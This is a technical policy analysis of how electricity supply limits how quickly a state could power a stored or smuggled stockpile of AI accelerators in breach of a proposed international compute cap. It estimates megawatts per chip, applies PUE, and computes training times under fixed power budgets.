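# Electric power as a limit on switching on a stockpile of AI chips

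## Stored chips, compute caps and what switching them on requires

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Analysts usually compare accelerators with Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend serve the same purpose as the H100. To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months, and more computation has mostly produced more capable models. Analysts count this computation in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and rate a chip by how many FLOP it performs each second.

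A compute cap is an agreed limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train an AI model. Its advocates want to slow or stop the development of AI that people could not control. They favor limiting computation because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before it is trained, whereas large-scale computation requires specialized chips that outsiders can count. No international cap is in force. Under one, a government might still own many idle AI chips and later decide to run them. It would need electricity to do so, and the time it took to get that electricity would be part of the warning time other governments had.

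### A cap on paper

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. In their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. A run above 10^22 FLOP but under the cap needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

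Developers have already trained models above the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. They set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year.

Inspectors cannot observe FLOP from a distance, so enforcement relies on tracking the hardware. The draft agreement counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is a quantity of chips with the same computing speed as one H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts that speed at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues use 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives nearly the same H100e count for most chips. Any cluster above 16 H100e, worth about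 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days of the agreement's start. Governments would register the type, number and location of the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, working at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The rule that matters most for a stockpile is that owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors or approved devices must continuously confirm that the chips stay off. Surplus and broken chips count as working ones until someone certifies their destruction. The coalition may also limit yearly chip production, so that no member can stockpile hardware and then withdraw.

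A country could therefore comply fully and still have a large, declared stock of switched-off chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that broke the agreement might then need very little time to restore its computing power, compared with a decade or more if governments had scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips, because people would lose useful AI services without them, and they trust monitoring backed by enforcement to be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how much time enforcers would have to act.

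### Breakout time and activation time

Inspectors may order accelerators kept off, but a government might also hide some as insurance against the agreement's collapse or a rival's cheating. It might leave these off because a running cluster draws power and sheds heat that others may notice. Newer accelerators typically displace older ones within a few years, so a hidden reserve loses value even if nobody finds it.

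Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and they measure breakout time from the start of the attempt to its success. Nobody knows how much training that success would take, so here breakout time means the time from the decision to break the agreement until a model has been trained above the cap, which an analyst can measure. Activation time is the part of breakout time from the decision to use a stockpile until a stated number of its chips have power and are running. The number matters because a state that needs two years to power a million chips may have ten thousand of them running in the first month.

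The state the chips are in matters as much as how many there are. Chips that inspectors ordered off may still be in their racks, in a hall with power and cooling connected, and restarting them could take days. Chips in a warehouse have no racks, power or cooling. A government could quietly finish other parts of a breakout beforehand, such as collecting data and writing and testing the training software, which need few chips. Power for the full fleet is harder to prepare in advance without building something.

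### How large a stockpile could be

Most of the public evidence concerns China, because American export controls have barred sales of the most advanced accelerators there since October 2022 and a gray market has developed in response. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a more careful estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

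Epoch AI reached that number by blending two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts with exports, using diversion cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from allegations, most of them untested in court, that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted its machines and that chips are missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI discounted the total for false or overstated claims, then scaled it up for undetected cases by assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light (range 10 to 80 percent), which gave roughly 530,000. The second estimate, roughly 700,000, multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each one sells and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors.

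The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Raising it from 10 to 80 percent changes the export-side estimate about eightfold, and the analysts took their central value partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records do little to settle the rate. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At roughly $25,000 per H100, the price implied by Epoch AI's case list, that is only about 500 chips.

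The 660,000 figure is in H100 equivalents. Many of the smuggled chips are newer Nvidia models that each count as more than one H100, so the physical number is lower, at about 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Most are probably running in commercial data centers now rather than sitting in a stockpile, since buyers paid well above list price, presumably to use them. But foreign sales records miss these chips, so a government could gather them up and hide them. The estimate also leaves out the other two-thirds or so of China's computing capacity, which came through legal imports and domestic production and which Beijing could under-declare too.

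The other way to size a stockpile is to estimate what share of the world's chips could escape a count. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, did this for "Plan A", its proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. The project's *AI 2040* presents the proposal as a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release on July 9, 2026. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centers and customer records from Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC can be used to trace others. The plan assumes that a cheating state hides the remaining 1.5 percent.

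The 1.5 percent assumption looks cautious. It is just above the range in the project's own modeling of covert projects, where a Chinese diversion effort begun a year before the deal would have between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of world AI computing capacity (an 80 percent interval). Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent or so is similar in size to the assumed figure, though it reflects where chips are now rather than how many a determined state could hide.

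The number of chips in a given share of the world's stock depends on the date. Epoch AI equates its 660,000 H100e with roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. A 1.5 percent share of that total is 330,000 H100e. The Plan A scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world by the start of 2029, when the same share would be 3 million. Each year of growth before an agreement therefore increases the number of chips a cheat could withhold, even if inspectors get no worse at finding them.

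### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the path to the chip

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts or, for large sites, megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount used over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 100 MW for thirty days uses 72,000 MWh. Similarly, a chip's speed in FLOP per second is a rate, like power, and the total FLOP that a compute cap limits is an amount, like energy.

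Confusing energy with power distorts estimates of activation time. A country's yearly electricity output, an energy figure, may far exceed anything its chips could use, yet a particular substation may not have 100 MW to spare in a given month. The reverse mistake is to judge a generator by its power rating alone. A 2 MW diesel unit with a day's fuel in its tank can deliver 48 MWh but must then be refuelled to keep running.

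Electricity passes through a series of machines between the power plant and the chip, each with its own maximum capacity. A generator feeds a transformer that raises the voltage for the transmission line. At the site, more transformers lower the voltage in stages, and switchgear (large circuit breakers and their controls) divides the power among the halls. Batteries cover short interruptions. Power supplies in the racks convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower it to about one volt. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, which pumps, chillers and fans must remove as fast as it is produced, or the chips slow down and then shut off. The part with the least capacity limits how many chips a site can run, so a spare power plant does not help a building that lacks a transformer or enough cooling.

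The leading machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Even wealthy companies with no need for secrecy struggle to power sites that large. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in early November 2025 that the company had chips in inventory it could not plug in. It was short of warm shells, the industry's term for finished buildings with power and cooling. A government with emergency powers might do better than Microsoft, but if it also had to keep the work hidden, it could easily do worse.

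### The steps of the estimate

An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a state holds can get to an activation time as follows:

1. Convert the chip count into megawatts at the site boundary, including servers, cooling and electrical losses.
2. Decide how many of the chips must run, and for how long, to reach the intended FLOP.
3. For each way of getting those megawatts, find the lead time, meaning the time from the order or request to a working supply.
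4. Add whatever transformers, cooling and buildings the supply does not bring with it. Jobs that crews can do side by side count once, at the length of the longest.
5. Judge whether other governments would notice the work, and how early.
6. Combine the results into a range of weeks, months or years, and name the assumption that moves it most.

The worked examples use stockpiles of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 accelerators, counting each packaged chip as one. The smallest is about the size of a mid-sized case in Epoch AI's list. The middle one has as many chips as the leading supercomputers of 2025. The largest is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for physical chips smuggled into China, and would require either most of those smuggled chips or a good deal of under-declared stock.

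The table gives the training time for each, once every chip is on. The times are calculated as if each accelerator were an H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed, as in Scher and colleagues' work. The right-hand column is for a model trained with a hundred times the compute their cap allows.

| Accelerators running | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
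| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

These times are lower bounds, because chips fail and networks stall, and a run on a million chips would take longer than the calculated seventeen minutes. Even so, training at the cap takes little time for all three stockpiles, and nearly all of the breakout time after the decision is spent waiting for power. At 10^26 FLOP, a state with 10,000 chips needs almost four months of computing, so getting power a few weeks sooner changes little. With a million chips, the computing takes about a day, and almost all of the delay is the wait for power.

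## Converting a chip count into megawatts

To find how much power a stock of chips needs, an analyst multiplies four numbers: the count of chips, the power a server uses for each chip inside it, an allowance for the equipment that connects the servers, and an allowance for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group sizes the world's large AI data centers, supplies standard values for both allowances. The formula is:

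facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE

The first three terms give IT power, and the last one converts it into what the site needs from its supply.

### What each factor covers

Server power per chip is the maker's maximum power rating for a whole server divided by the number of accelerators in it. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W but an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the other 575 W to the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards, fans and power supplies.

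The factor of 1.14 covers equipment outside the accelerator servers, such as network switches, the optical transceivers that carry data between racks, storage, and machines without accelerators. Epoch AI chose the value after consulting experts and studying the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and applies it to every type of chip. Patel and Nishball allow about 10 percent for this equipment with H100s, so using their figure instead would change the result by less than 4 percent.

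Peak PUE matters more. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. At 1.4, every 100 MW of computing equipment needs another 40 MW for chillers, pumps, fans, lighting and losses. The evidence for these values is mostly yearly averages. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centers, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its own in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used 1.10 for AI data centers that year. Peak PUE should be somewhat higher, because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days and the supply has to cover those too.

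Cooling accounts for most of the overhead, and the power it takes varies widely with the method. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites estimates that cooling has historically taken 25 to 40 percent of the electricity in air-cooled data centers on land. In Project Natick, Microsoft's experimental seabed capsule, it took 3 percent. Newer racks need less power for cooling because they can use warm water. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a study of Nvidia's latest rack, reports that the rack accepts water at 45°C, so in many climates outdoor fans can do the cooling without chillers. The previous generation can also take water above 40°C, but most operators still design for 20 to 30°C.

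A government that rushes stored chips into converted buildings is unlikely to match Google's efficiency, so 1.4 is the safer assumption unless the chips are going into a site that a large cloud company built.

### A hundred thousand H100s

Servers holding 100,000 H100s need 127.5 MW at rated power. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 145 MW of IT power, and the whole facility needs 174 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 or 203 MW at 1.4. Facility power is proportional to the number of chips, so 10,000 H100s need 17 to 20 MW and a million need 1.7 to 2.0 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), roughly the output of two nuclear reactors.

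Published figures for the same 100,000 chips range from 70 MW to about 200 MW, mostly because they cover different equipment. The 70 MW figure covers only the chips, at 700 W each. Servers bring the total to about 130 MW, and networking and storage bring it to about 150 MW. Patel and Nishball use 150 MW, although their own components add up to 140 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page on xAI's first large data center in Memphis, gives 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, which implies about 9.8 kW per server rather than 10.2 kW.

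Cooling accounts for the rest of the power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplied a chip's rating by 2.03 for all other hardware and then by PUE, giving 156 MW for H100s in 2025. Patel and Nishball estimate that the cluster would use 1.59 million MWh a year, an average of 181 MW. This is more than their 150 MW of IT power, so it must include cooling.

Teague and colleagues assumed that a training run on 100,000 H100e would need 150 MW in the base case and 200 MW in a high-end case where the builder used denser chips such as the B200. The higher number fits 100,000 physical B200s, which need about 190 MW of IT power. But it takes only about 40,000 B200s to supply 100,000 H100e, and these need roughly 75 MW.

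For a grid connection, a power plant or a row of generators, the analyst needs facility power, because the supply must also run the cooling. For an existing data center, which already has cooling, the analyst needs critical IT power, the measure the industry usually uses for such sites. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* defines it as the maximum power of the IT equipment. The chips' own 70 MW is the wrong figure in both cases.

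### Newer chips and Chinese chips

Nvidia now sells most of its accelerators in racks of 72 that work as one machine. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses 120 kW for the GB200 rack and 135 kW for the GB300 rack. According to the paper, Nvidia has published no rack power for the newer Vera Rubin. Chu and colleagues put that rack at 180 kW if the owner runs each chip at up to 1,800 W, and 220 kW at up to 2,300 W.

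Huawei's figures are less direct. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, uses about four times the power of a GB200 rack, or 1.25 to 1.46 kW a chip if the GB200 rack draws 120 to 140 kW. The table's figure for Huawei's power per unit of computing comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e of older Ascend chips (the 910B and 910C). The row for Google's TPUs uses data on the newest building in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and has no per-chip entries because Google does not publish rated power for all of its TPUs.

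| System | Server power per chip (kW) | H100e per chip | IT power per 100,000 chips (MW) | IT power per 100,000 H100e (MW) | Facility power per 100,000 H100e (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 8-chip server | 1.28 | 1 | 145 | 145 | 174–203 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 1.67 | 2.5 | 190 | 75 | 90–105 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 1.88 | 2.5 | 214 | 85 | 102–118 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 2.5–3.1 | 8.8 | 285–348 | 32–39 | 39–55 |
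| Huawei Ascend 910B/910C | 1.25–1.46 | 0.7–0.8 | 143–166 | 210 | 252–294 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned site) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 178 | 365 | 438–511 |
| Google TPU (2026 building) | – | – | – | 71 | 85–100 |

The last column applies a peak PUE of 1.2 at the low end and 1.4 at the high end.

The Ascend 950DT row is the least certain. Epoch AI projects that a new Horinger building, due in early 2028, will add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e. The building can hold 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI assumes it will be about 76 percent full. The per-chip figures are correct only if the 135 MW is also based on 76 percent occupancy. On these numbers, the newer Huawei chip needs more power per H100e than the older ones, but H100e counts only peak 8-bit speed and does not reflect better memory.

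Power per chip has risen with each Nvidia generation, while power per H100e has mostly fallen. About 11,300 Vera Rubin chips provide 100,000 H100e and need 39 to 55 MW. Providing the same H100e with Ascend 950DTs would take something like 440 to 510 MW, around ten times as much. An analyst must therefore know, or guess, which chips are in a stockpile before converting its H100e total into megawatts.

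The H100e count for Vera Rubin also depends on which speed is compared. Nvidia lists one Rubin chip at 17.5 quadrillion FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, which equals 8.8 H100s. By 16-bit speed, the measure in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, it equals only 4. An analyst who combined a treaty register's H100e count for a Rubin stockpile with a megawatt figure from the table would be wrong by a factor of 2.2.

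The stock of smuggled chips in China is estimated at 660,000 H100e but only 466,000 physical chips. Multiplying 660,000 by the H100's 1.45 kW of IT power gives 959 MW, or 1,150 to 1,340 MW of facility power. If the stock consists of H100-class and GB200-class chips, however, about 127,000 of the 466,000 must be GB200-class to reach 660,000 H100e. That mix needs about 734 MW of IT power, or 880 to 1,030 MW of facility power, so treating every H100e as an H100 overstates the requirement by about 30 percent.

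Makers' claims about whole sites need the same care. Nvidia advertises a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2.5 kW per chip for everything on the site. Even the lower-power 180 kW rack uses that much per chip before any networking or cooling. By the formula, 100 MW supports about 29,000 chips at that setting with a peak PUE of 1.2, and about 20,500 at the higher setting with a peak PUE of 1.4. According to a footnote, Nvidia's number depends on its own site design and power-management software, so the chips presumably run well below their maximum power. Owners can lower the power limit on each chip to fit more of them onto a fixed supply, and a state short of electricity could do the same.

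### Rated power and measured power

The formula uses rated power, but real servers draw less. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered one eight-chip H100 server while it trained an image classifier and Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized language model. The draw peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below the rated 10.2 kW, even though the chips were almost fully busy. The likely reason is that the rating allows for every part reaching its maximum at once.

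That measurement covered one server running two fairly small jobs. On a large cluster the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so their peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which power draw was only about 3 percent below the maximum rating during training and about 21 percent below it during inference, the running of finished models for users. The training figure is compatible with the single-server result if the accelerators come close to their own ratings while the fans, processors and network cards around them do not. A planner can rely on some slack in the server's power rating but should expect almost none in the chips' ratings.

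Operators already plan for less power than the manufacturer's rating. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a 2026 paper on a fleet of about 83,000 GB200 chips, budgets 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s. That is 1.11 kW per chip, compared with 1.28 kW under the rating and 1.05 kW in measurements by Latif and colleagues. For GB200s at full power, it budgets 56.2 kW for 36 chips, or 1.56 kW each, compared with 1.67 kW each in the 120 kW rack.

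H100 servers draw a measured 8.4 kW, about 82 percent of their rating, so 100,000 H100s need about 120 MW of IT power instead of the 145 MW implied by the rating. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, a site built to the rating would have 31 to 36 MW of unused capacity, and the same supply could run about 121,000 chips. A company that builds to the rating loses money on equipment it never fully uses. For an analyst estimating warning time, using rated power makes the cheating state look slower than it is. The measured draw is therefore the more cautious input, and the rating gives the longer estimate of warning time.

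Average power, which determines how much fuel or energy a site uses, is lower still. SemiAnalysis puts it at more than 80 percent of critical IT power for AI training, compared with 50 to 60 percent for ordinary cloud computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that reported peak power was about 1.5 times higher than average draw during a standard benchmark, though its sample consisted of machines on the Top500 list, many of them built for science.

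### Checking the formula against real sites

The best test of the formula is the Texas campus that Oracle equips for OpenAI, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Its developer, Crusoe, reported both the power and the number of chips, so the two can be compared without relying on Epoch AI's model. Each building holds about 50,000 GB200-type chips and has 103 MW of IT power. The formula gives 95 MW with 120 kW racks and 111 MW with 140 kW racks, so the reported figure falls within its range. Oracle said in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer, which is also 103 MW per building.

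Abilene also provides a check on the cooling allowance. Epoch AI compared six sources on facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Dividing that by 103 MW of IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4 for companies outside the largest cloud firms. This match is weaker evidence than the chip check because some of the six sources were Epoch AI's own models.

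At Colossus 1, xAI installed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200-type chips. Using rated power and 120 kW racks, the formula gives 348 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists 340 MW, but this is weak evidence for the formula because Epoch AI calculated its number in much the same way. Anthropic provided an independent check in May 2026, when it announced that it would use the whole site, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Those figures are minimums, so they rule out actual power far below 348 MW but not above it.

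The filing for SpaceX's stock offering gives more precise numbers for the second Memphis site. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI reads that as server power and multiplies by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. On that reading, each rack draws 137 kW, well above the 120 kW usually quoted. If the 210 MW already includes networking, each rack draws about 121 kW, which matches the formula almost exactly. Cooling equipment visible in satellite images gives some support to Epoch AI's reading. The two readings differ by 14 percent, a typical error when a company does not define its terms.

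Epoch AI estimated Google Omaha's power from its cooling equipment and its chip count from that power, so the site cannot serve as a test of the formula. It does show that buildings with the same power can differ widely in computing capacity. Each building there has 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e, the third holds about 111,000, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to hold roughly 400,000 in 2028.

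### Where estimates go wrong

The most common errors come from counting the wrong object. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip", a board with two accelerators and one ordinary processor, so a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips but 72 accelerators. Epoch AI finds that industry sources who report "50,000 GB200" chips usually mean 50,000 accelerators. Reading the figure as superchips doubles the power estimate. Each Rubin accelerator, like Huawei's 910C, contains two large pieces of silicon called dies. Chu and colleagues write that Nvidia first named the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, and changed the name to NVL72 in late December 2025. A report of 144,000 Rubin "GPUs" from before the change may therefore refer to 72,000 packaged chips.

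A building's power capacity, if known, often shows whether its GB200 count refers to superchips, which hold two accelerators each, or to single accelerators. The Abilene building has 103 MW. If its 50,000 GB200s were superchips, it would hold 100,000 accelerators and need at least 190 MW, so the count must refer to single accelerators.

Speed ratings can cause a similar error. Nvidia's older datasheets list 8-bit speed "with sparsity", a mode that skips half the arithmetic and that few developers use, so Epoch AI halves the number before converting to H100e. The Rubin datasheet lists 8-bit speed without sparsity. An analyst who halves both numbers, or neither, gets H100e per chip wrong by a factor of two, and therefore megawatts per H100e as well.

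Adding up the capacity of a rack's power supplies can also overstate its load. A Vera Rubin rack has four 110 kW power shelves, or 440 kW in total, but one is a spare and the rack draws at most about 220 kW. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* treats the shelves as a ceiling on the rack's power draw, not as its consumption.

Average and peak PUE are easy to confuse because both are called PUE. A planner who applied Google's yearly average of 1.09 to 100,000 H100s would order 158 MW. If the peak PUE were 1.2, the site would need 174 MW on the hottest afternoons, and the operator would have to switch off about 9,000 chips until the weather cooled. Conversely, using peak PUE to calculate a year's energy use overstates the fuel a site burns.

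Weather also affects how soon a stockpile could start. A state could run more chips from the same power connection in January than in July, and if the training run would last only a few weeks, it might accept shutting some down during hot spells. An estimate of the shortest possible activation time should therefore use the PUE for the season in question, and an estimate for a fleet that must run all year should use the summer peak.

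## Running fewer chips for longer on a fixed power supply

Training a model takes a fixed amount of computation, so a state that is willing to wait can do it by powering only a small part of its stockpile. If 20 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, would produce the model within a few months, an analyst who considers only how long it would take to power a million chips will overestimate the warning time.

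### Training time on a power budget

Two formulas connect the power supply to the length of a run:

chips running = power budget ÷ facility power per chip

training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips running × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

The first result cannot exceed the number of chips the state owns. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the training calculation, averaged over the run. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because the run stops when something breaks.

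An H100 has a peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, so at 35 percent utilization it does 693 trillion useful FLOP per second. If each chip needs 1.9 kW of facility power, near the middle of the range in the previous section, a fleet of 100,000 draws 190 MW and finishes a 10^26 FLOP run in about 17 days. On 20 MW the state can run only about 10,500 chips, and the same run takes 159 days, or about five months. A 10^27 FLOP run on 200 MW takes just as long, since both the work and the number of chips are ten times larger.

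Both 10^26 FLOP runs use the same energy, about 76,000 MWh. Under these assumptions, the number of days needed for 10^26 FLOP is 3,170 divided by the power supply in megawatts. A state needs 106 MW to finish in 30 days, 35 MW to finish in 90 days, and less than 9 MW to finish in a year. Adding chips beyond what the power supply can run does not shorten the training.

The 35 percent utilization figure comes from benchmarks and one large published run. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports 8-bit utilization of about 43 percent when training Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, on 576 to 2,304 H100s. For the smaller Llama 3 70B, utilization fell from 38.1 percent on 64 chips to 35.5 percent on 2,048. Meta's run of the 405B model used 16,000 H100s and reached 41 percent in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 54 percent in the benchmark. Reducing the 43 percent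 by the same proportion gives 33 percent. Some of the gap may come from software rather than scale. In another test in the same article, a year of software updates raised 8-bit utilization on the same chips from 29.5 to 39.5 percent. A state with the older software would need 20 days for the 17-day run.

A chip's peak speed and its utilization must be given for the same number format. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so at Meta's 41 percent utilization in 16-bit, the 17-day run would take four weeks. The training times given earlier for the three stockpiles assumed half of peak 8-bit speed. At 35 percent of that peak, they would be about 40 percent longer.

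The power budget also needs to account for power that a site receives but cannot use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a 150 MW Meta data center where engineers found 5 to 10 percent of the power stranded. Some switchboards had spare capacity while others were nearly full, and moving racks to even out the load would have meant relaying the fiber between them. Losing 10 percent of a 20 MW supply would add about 18 days to the five-month run.

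### Newer chips and the limits in proposed agreements

A GB200-class chip has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 and needs about 2.5 kW of facility power. A 20 MW supply can run about 8,100 of them, which would finish 10^26 FLOP in 82 days, compared with 159 days for H100s on the same supply at the same utilization. Meta's planners got nearly the same ratio, calculating that 150 MW would support either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, which would do 1.9 times as much work. Vera Rubin racks would take 33 to 46 days, but only if the developer could use their 8-bit speed as fully as an H100's.

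Whether 20 MW is enough depends mostly on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training above a specific number of FLOP. The limit is 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in the proposal by Al Ramiah's group, and 10^27 in the proposals by Miotti's group and Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the time to reach each limit, plus 10^26 for comparison.

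| Total FLOP | H100s on 2 MW | H100s on 20 MW | H100s on 200 MW | GB200s on 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 days | 38 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| 10^25 | 5 months | 16 days | 38 hours | 8 days |
| 10^26 | 4.3 years | 5 months | 16 days | 82 days |
| 10^27 | 43 years | 4.3 years | 5 months | 2.3 years |

Power is hardly an obstacle to a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which about 1,050 H100s on 2 MW can finish in just over two weeks. For 10^27 FLOP, a state with H100s needs hundreds of megawatts to finish within a few months. A low cap on training compute is therefore easy to break on a small power supply, but a model just over a low cap is also less likely to be dangerous. Other governments care about how long it would take to train a model they would fear.

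Miotti's group and Aguirre also limit computing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. If inspectors counted peak 8-bit speed, the lower limit would allow about 5,000 H100s, drawing 10 MW, and the higher about 50,000, drawing 96 MW. At 35 percent utilization, a state would need nine years to reach 10^27 FLOP under the lower limit and eleven months under the higher. A speed limit thus constrains a state in much the same way as a shortage of power.

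Recent evidence suggests that capable models need less computation than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and added that the FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning, the training stage after a model has learned to predict text.

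Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He reasoned that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, an equivalent model would take about 10^26 with this year's better training methods. At Meta's 16-bit utilization, 200 MW of H100s would need 81 days for the first model and 27 for the second. His starting figure is a guess, but the threefold drop illustrates why analysts should not treat the FLOP target as fixed. When better methods cut the target, they cut the power needed to meet a given deadline by the same factor.

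### Power capping

An accelerator's owner can cap its power draw, and the chip slows its clock to stay under the cap. Near the top of the chip's power range, lowering the cap reduces speed only a little. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so the last few percent of speed use a disproportionate share of the electricity. Many steps in training are also limited by memory or the network, and a slower clock does not delay those.

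Meta's engineers simulated lower power limits for GB200 chips before installing them. Lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W cut each chip's speed by 5 percent and its power by 16.7 percent, and lowering it to 900 W cut them by 12 and 25 percent. The gain for the whole site was smaller than these figures imply, because the processors, network cards and switches around each chip draw about as much power as before. With the number of chips adjusted to use the same supply, total computing rose 9 percent at 1,000 W and only 6 percent at 900 W. Meta planned for 960 W, which let it fit 86,000 chips instead of 74,000 and was expected to provide about 11 percent more computing. After measuring the real racks, the engineers found enough spare power to raise the limit to 1,020 W.

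Running more chips at lower speed increases total computation as long as each chip's speed falls by a smaller percentage than its use of site power. It also requires spare chips. A company has to buy the extra 12,000, while a state with a surplus in storage already owns them but still needs servers, racks and cabling for them. If the power supply can run the whole stockpile at full speed, capping the chips' power only makes the run take longer.

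The gain is modest: with 11 percent more computing, the 82-day run on GB200s takes 74 days. Nvidia advertises a larger gain. In its tests, software cut the power that a site must reserve for each GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW, enough to fit 39 percent more racks, with no loss of throughput. But in those tests the racks were running finished models for users, and much of the saving came from letting some racks use power that others had reserved but weren't using. In a large training job all the racks work hard at the same time, and Nvidia expects sites that mostly train to start with fewer racks.

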